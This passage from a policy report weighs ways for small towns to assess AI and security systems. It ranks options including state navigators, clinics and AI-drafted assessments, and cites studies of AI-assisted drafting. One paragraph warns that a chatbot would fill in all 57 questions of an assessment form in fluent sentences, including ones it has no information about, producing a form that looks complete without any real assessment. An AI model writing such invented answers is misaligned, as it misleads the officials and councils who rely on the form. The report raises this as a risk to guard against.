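A clerk can already paste a contract and a blank assessment form into a chatbot and get a completed form within minutes, but nobody seems to have published a trial of this in a small government. In February 2026, the National League of Cities announced a partnership around Sally AI, a product that turns technical security data into advice for officials. The announcement described only a planned pilot and gave no results (National League of Cities, 2026).

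Trials in other fields have had mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) describes a system that drafted parts of applications to begin human drug trials. It produced first drafts much faster than usual, but the comparison used industry benchmarks instead of timing writers on the same task. An assessor scored the two drafts 70% and 78% for quality, and experts still had to finish them.

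Doctors who tested AI-drafted reports on 24 patients saved little or no time, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026). They rated the drafts about as good as their own (4.86, where 5 was their usual standard), but they were responsible for the patients and had to check everything. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes a software experiment in which people who inspected documents with ChatGPT's help took about as long as people without it.

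The AI models available in late 2026 are much better than the ones in these studies, so they should write better drafts. The clerk would still have to check the local facts. In the worked example, a short assessment takes 15 hours of town staff time: ten in meetings and five for the clerk's preparation and writing. If AI removed all five, the town would save ten hours on its two high-risk systems, cutting its total for the year from 54 hours to 44. AI might also save the attorney some research time, although the attorney would want to check its work.

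AI is more useful for the product facts, which someone has usually written down. *RiskRAG* (2025) presents a tool that generates risk reports about AI models, and in a preliminary study people preferred its reports to the risk sections that developers publish. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes a similar division of work, in which a climate assessment team used AI to find and summarise sources but mostly left checking statements to human colleagues.

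The larger danger is that a town completes the form without assessing the system. The evaluators of the Dutch human-rights assessments could recognise poor ones by their missing answers and stray keywords. A chatbot would answer all 57 questions in full sentences, including those about how officers respond to alerts, which it has no information about. The form would look better than most of the Dutch ones even if nobody in the town had discussed the system. A reviewer could ask for facts a third party can check, such as the number of alerts in the log and the date the council discussed them. The clerk could also use the chatbot to draft questions for the vendor and the police chief from the contract.

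### What a town gives up

If an outsider writes the assessment, the council may file it unread and miss the conversation, which the Dutch evaluators found worth having even where the paperwork was poor. The outsider should therefore do the research and writing, while the clerk and the police chief attend the meeting and the council votes on what to change. An outsider can also improve the conversation, since a state specialist can ask the chief awkward questions that a lower-ranking clerk may find hard to ask.

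Reliance on vendors' claims is harder to fix. GovRAMP's independent firms check security, but the vendor chooses and pays them, and only the vendor answers the questions about AI. A state or purchasing group can at least refuse to list a product whose maker withholds test results. One city in Johnson's study, acting alone, rejected a vendor that called basic performance information "proprietary", because the city's policy treated that answer as unacceptable.

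Outside help can also disappear when its funding ends. Minnesota's programme relies on two federal grant programmes (MNIT, 2025), one of which has since expired. Axios' *Cyber funding cuts could expose Minnesota, IT head warns* (2025) reported the state's top IT official's warning in April 2025 that losing the money could leave counties, schools and towns without a "deadbolt on the door". MS-ISAC lost 70% of its members after its federal money ended. Illinois reduced this risk by moving its navigators' pay to the state budget.

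A funding gap would probably do less harm to assessments than to monitoring. Monitoring protects a local government only while the state pays for it, but a completed assessment and any rule the council adopted because of it remain useful until the software or its use changes. For a set of cameras, that might be a year or two.

### Which options come out ahead

The ranking below, with 1 as the best, reflects how strong the evidence is that each option gets small governments' risks assessed and how little work a clerk has to do. Both are judgments, and the evidence comes almost entirely from security.

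| Option | Evidence | Ease for the clerk | What the clerk still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| State navigators | 1 | 4 | Host a visit and take the findings to the council |
| University clinics | 2 | 5 | Apply, then answer students' questions over a semester |
| Insurers' questionnaires | 3 | 8 | Find and give every answer |
| Product certification | 4 | 2 | Look up the product, then judge its local use |
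| State-bought services | 5 | 3 | Sign up |
| Assisted self-assessment | 6 | 7 | Ask for an expert and work through the form |
| AI-drafted assessments | 7 | 6 | Check every statement and add the local facts |
| Cooperative contracts with a review built in | 8 | 1 | Buy from the contract |

A state would do best to combine the easiest options, which mostly deal with the product, with navigators, who have the best record on what happens inside the office. It could publish a list of reviewed products and send a specialist to towns with high-risk systems. The example town's clerk could then check six products against the list in an hour and a half. Two-hour meetings about the plate readers and the hiring software, each with the clerk and a department head, would take eight staff hours, and presenting the findings to the council would take another two. The total would be about 12 hours instead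 of 54.

That estimate assumes the list includes all six products. If the two high-risk systems were missing, the specialist would have to get the facts about them from the vendors, but could reuse those facts in the next town that had bought the same cameras.
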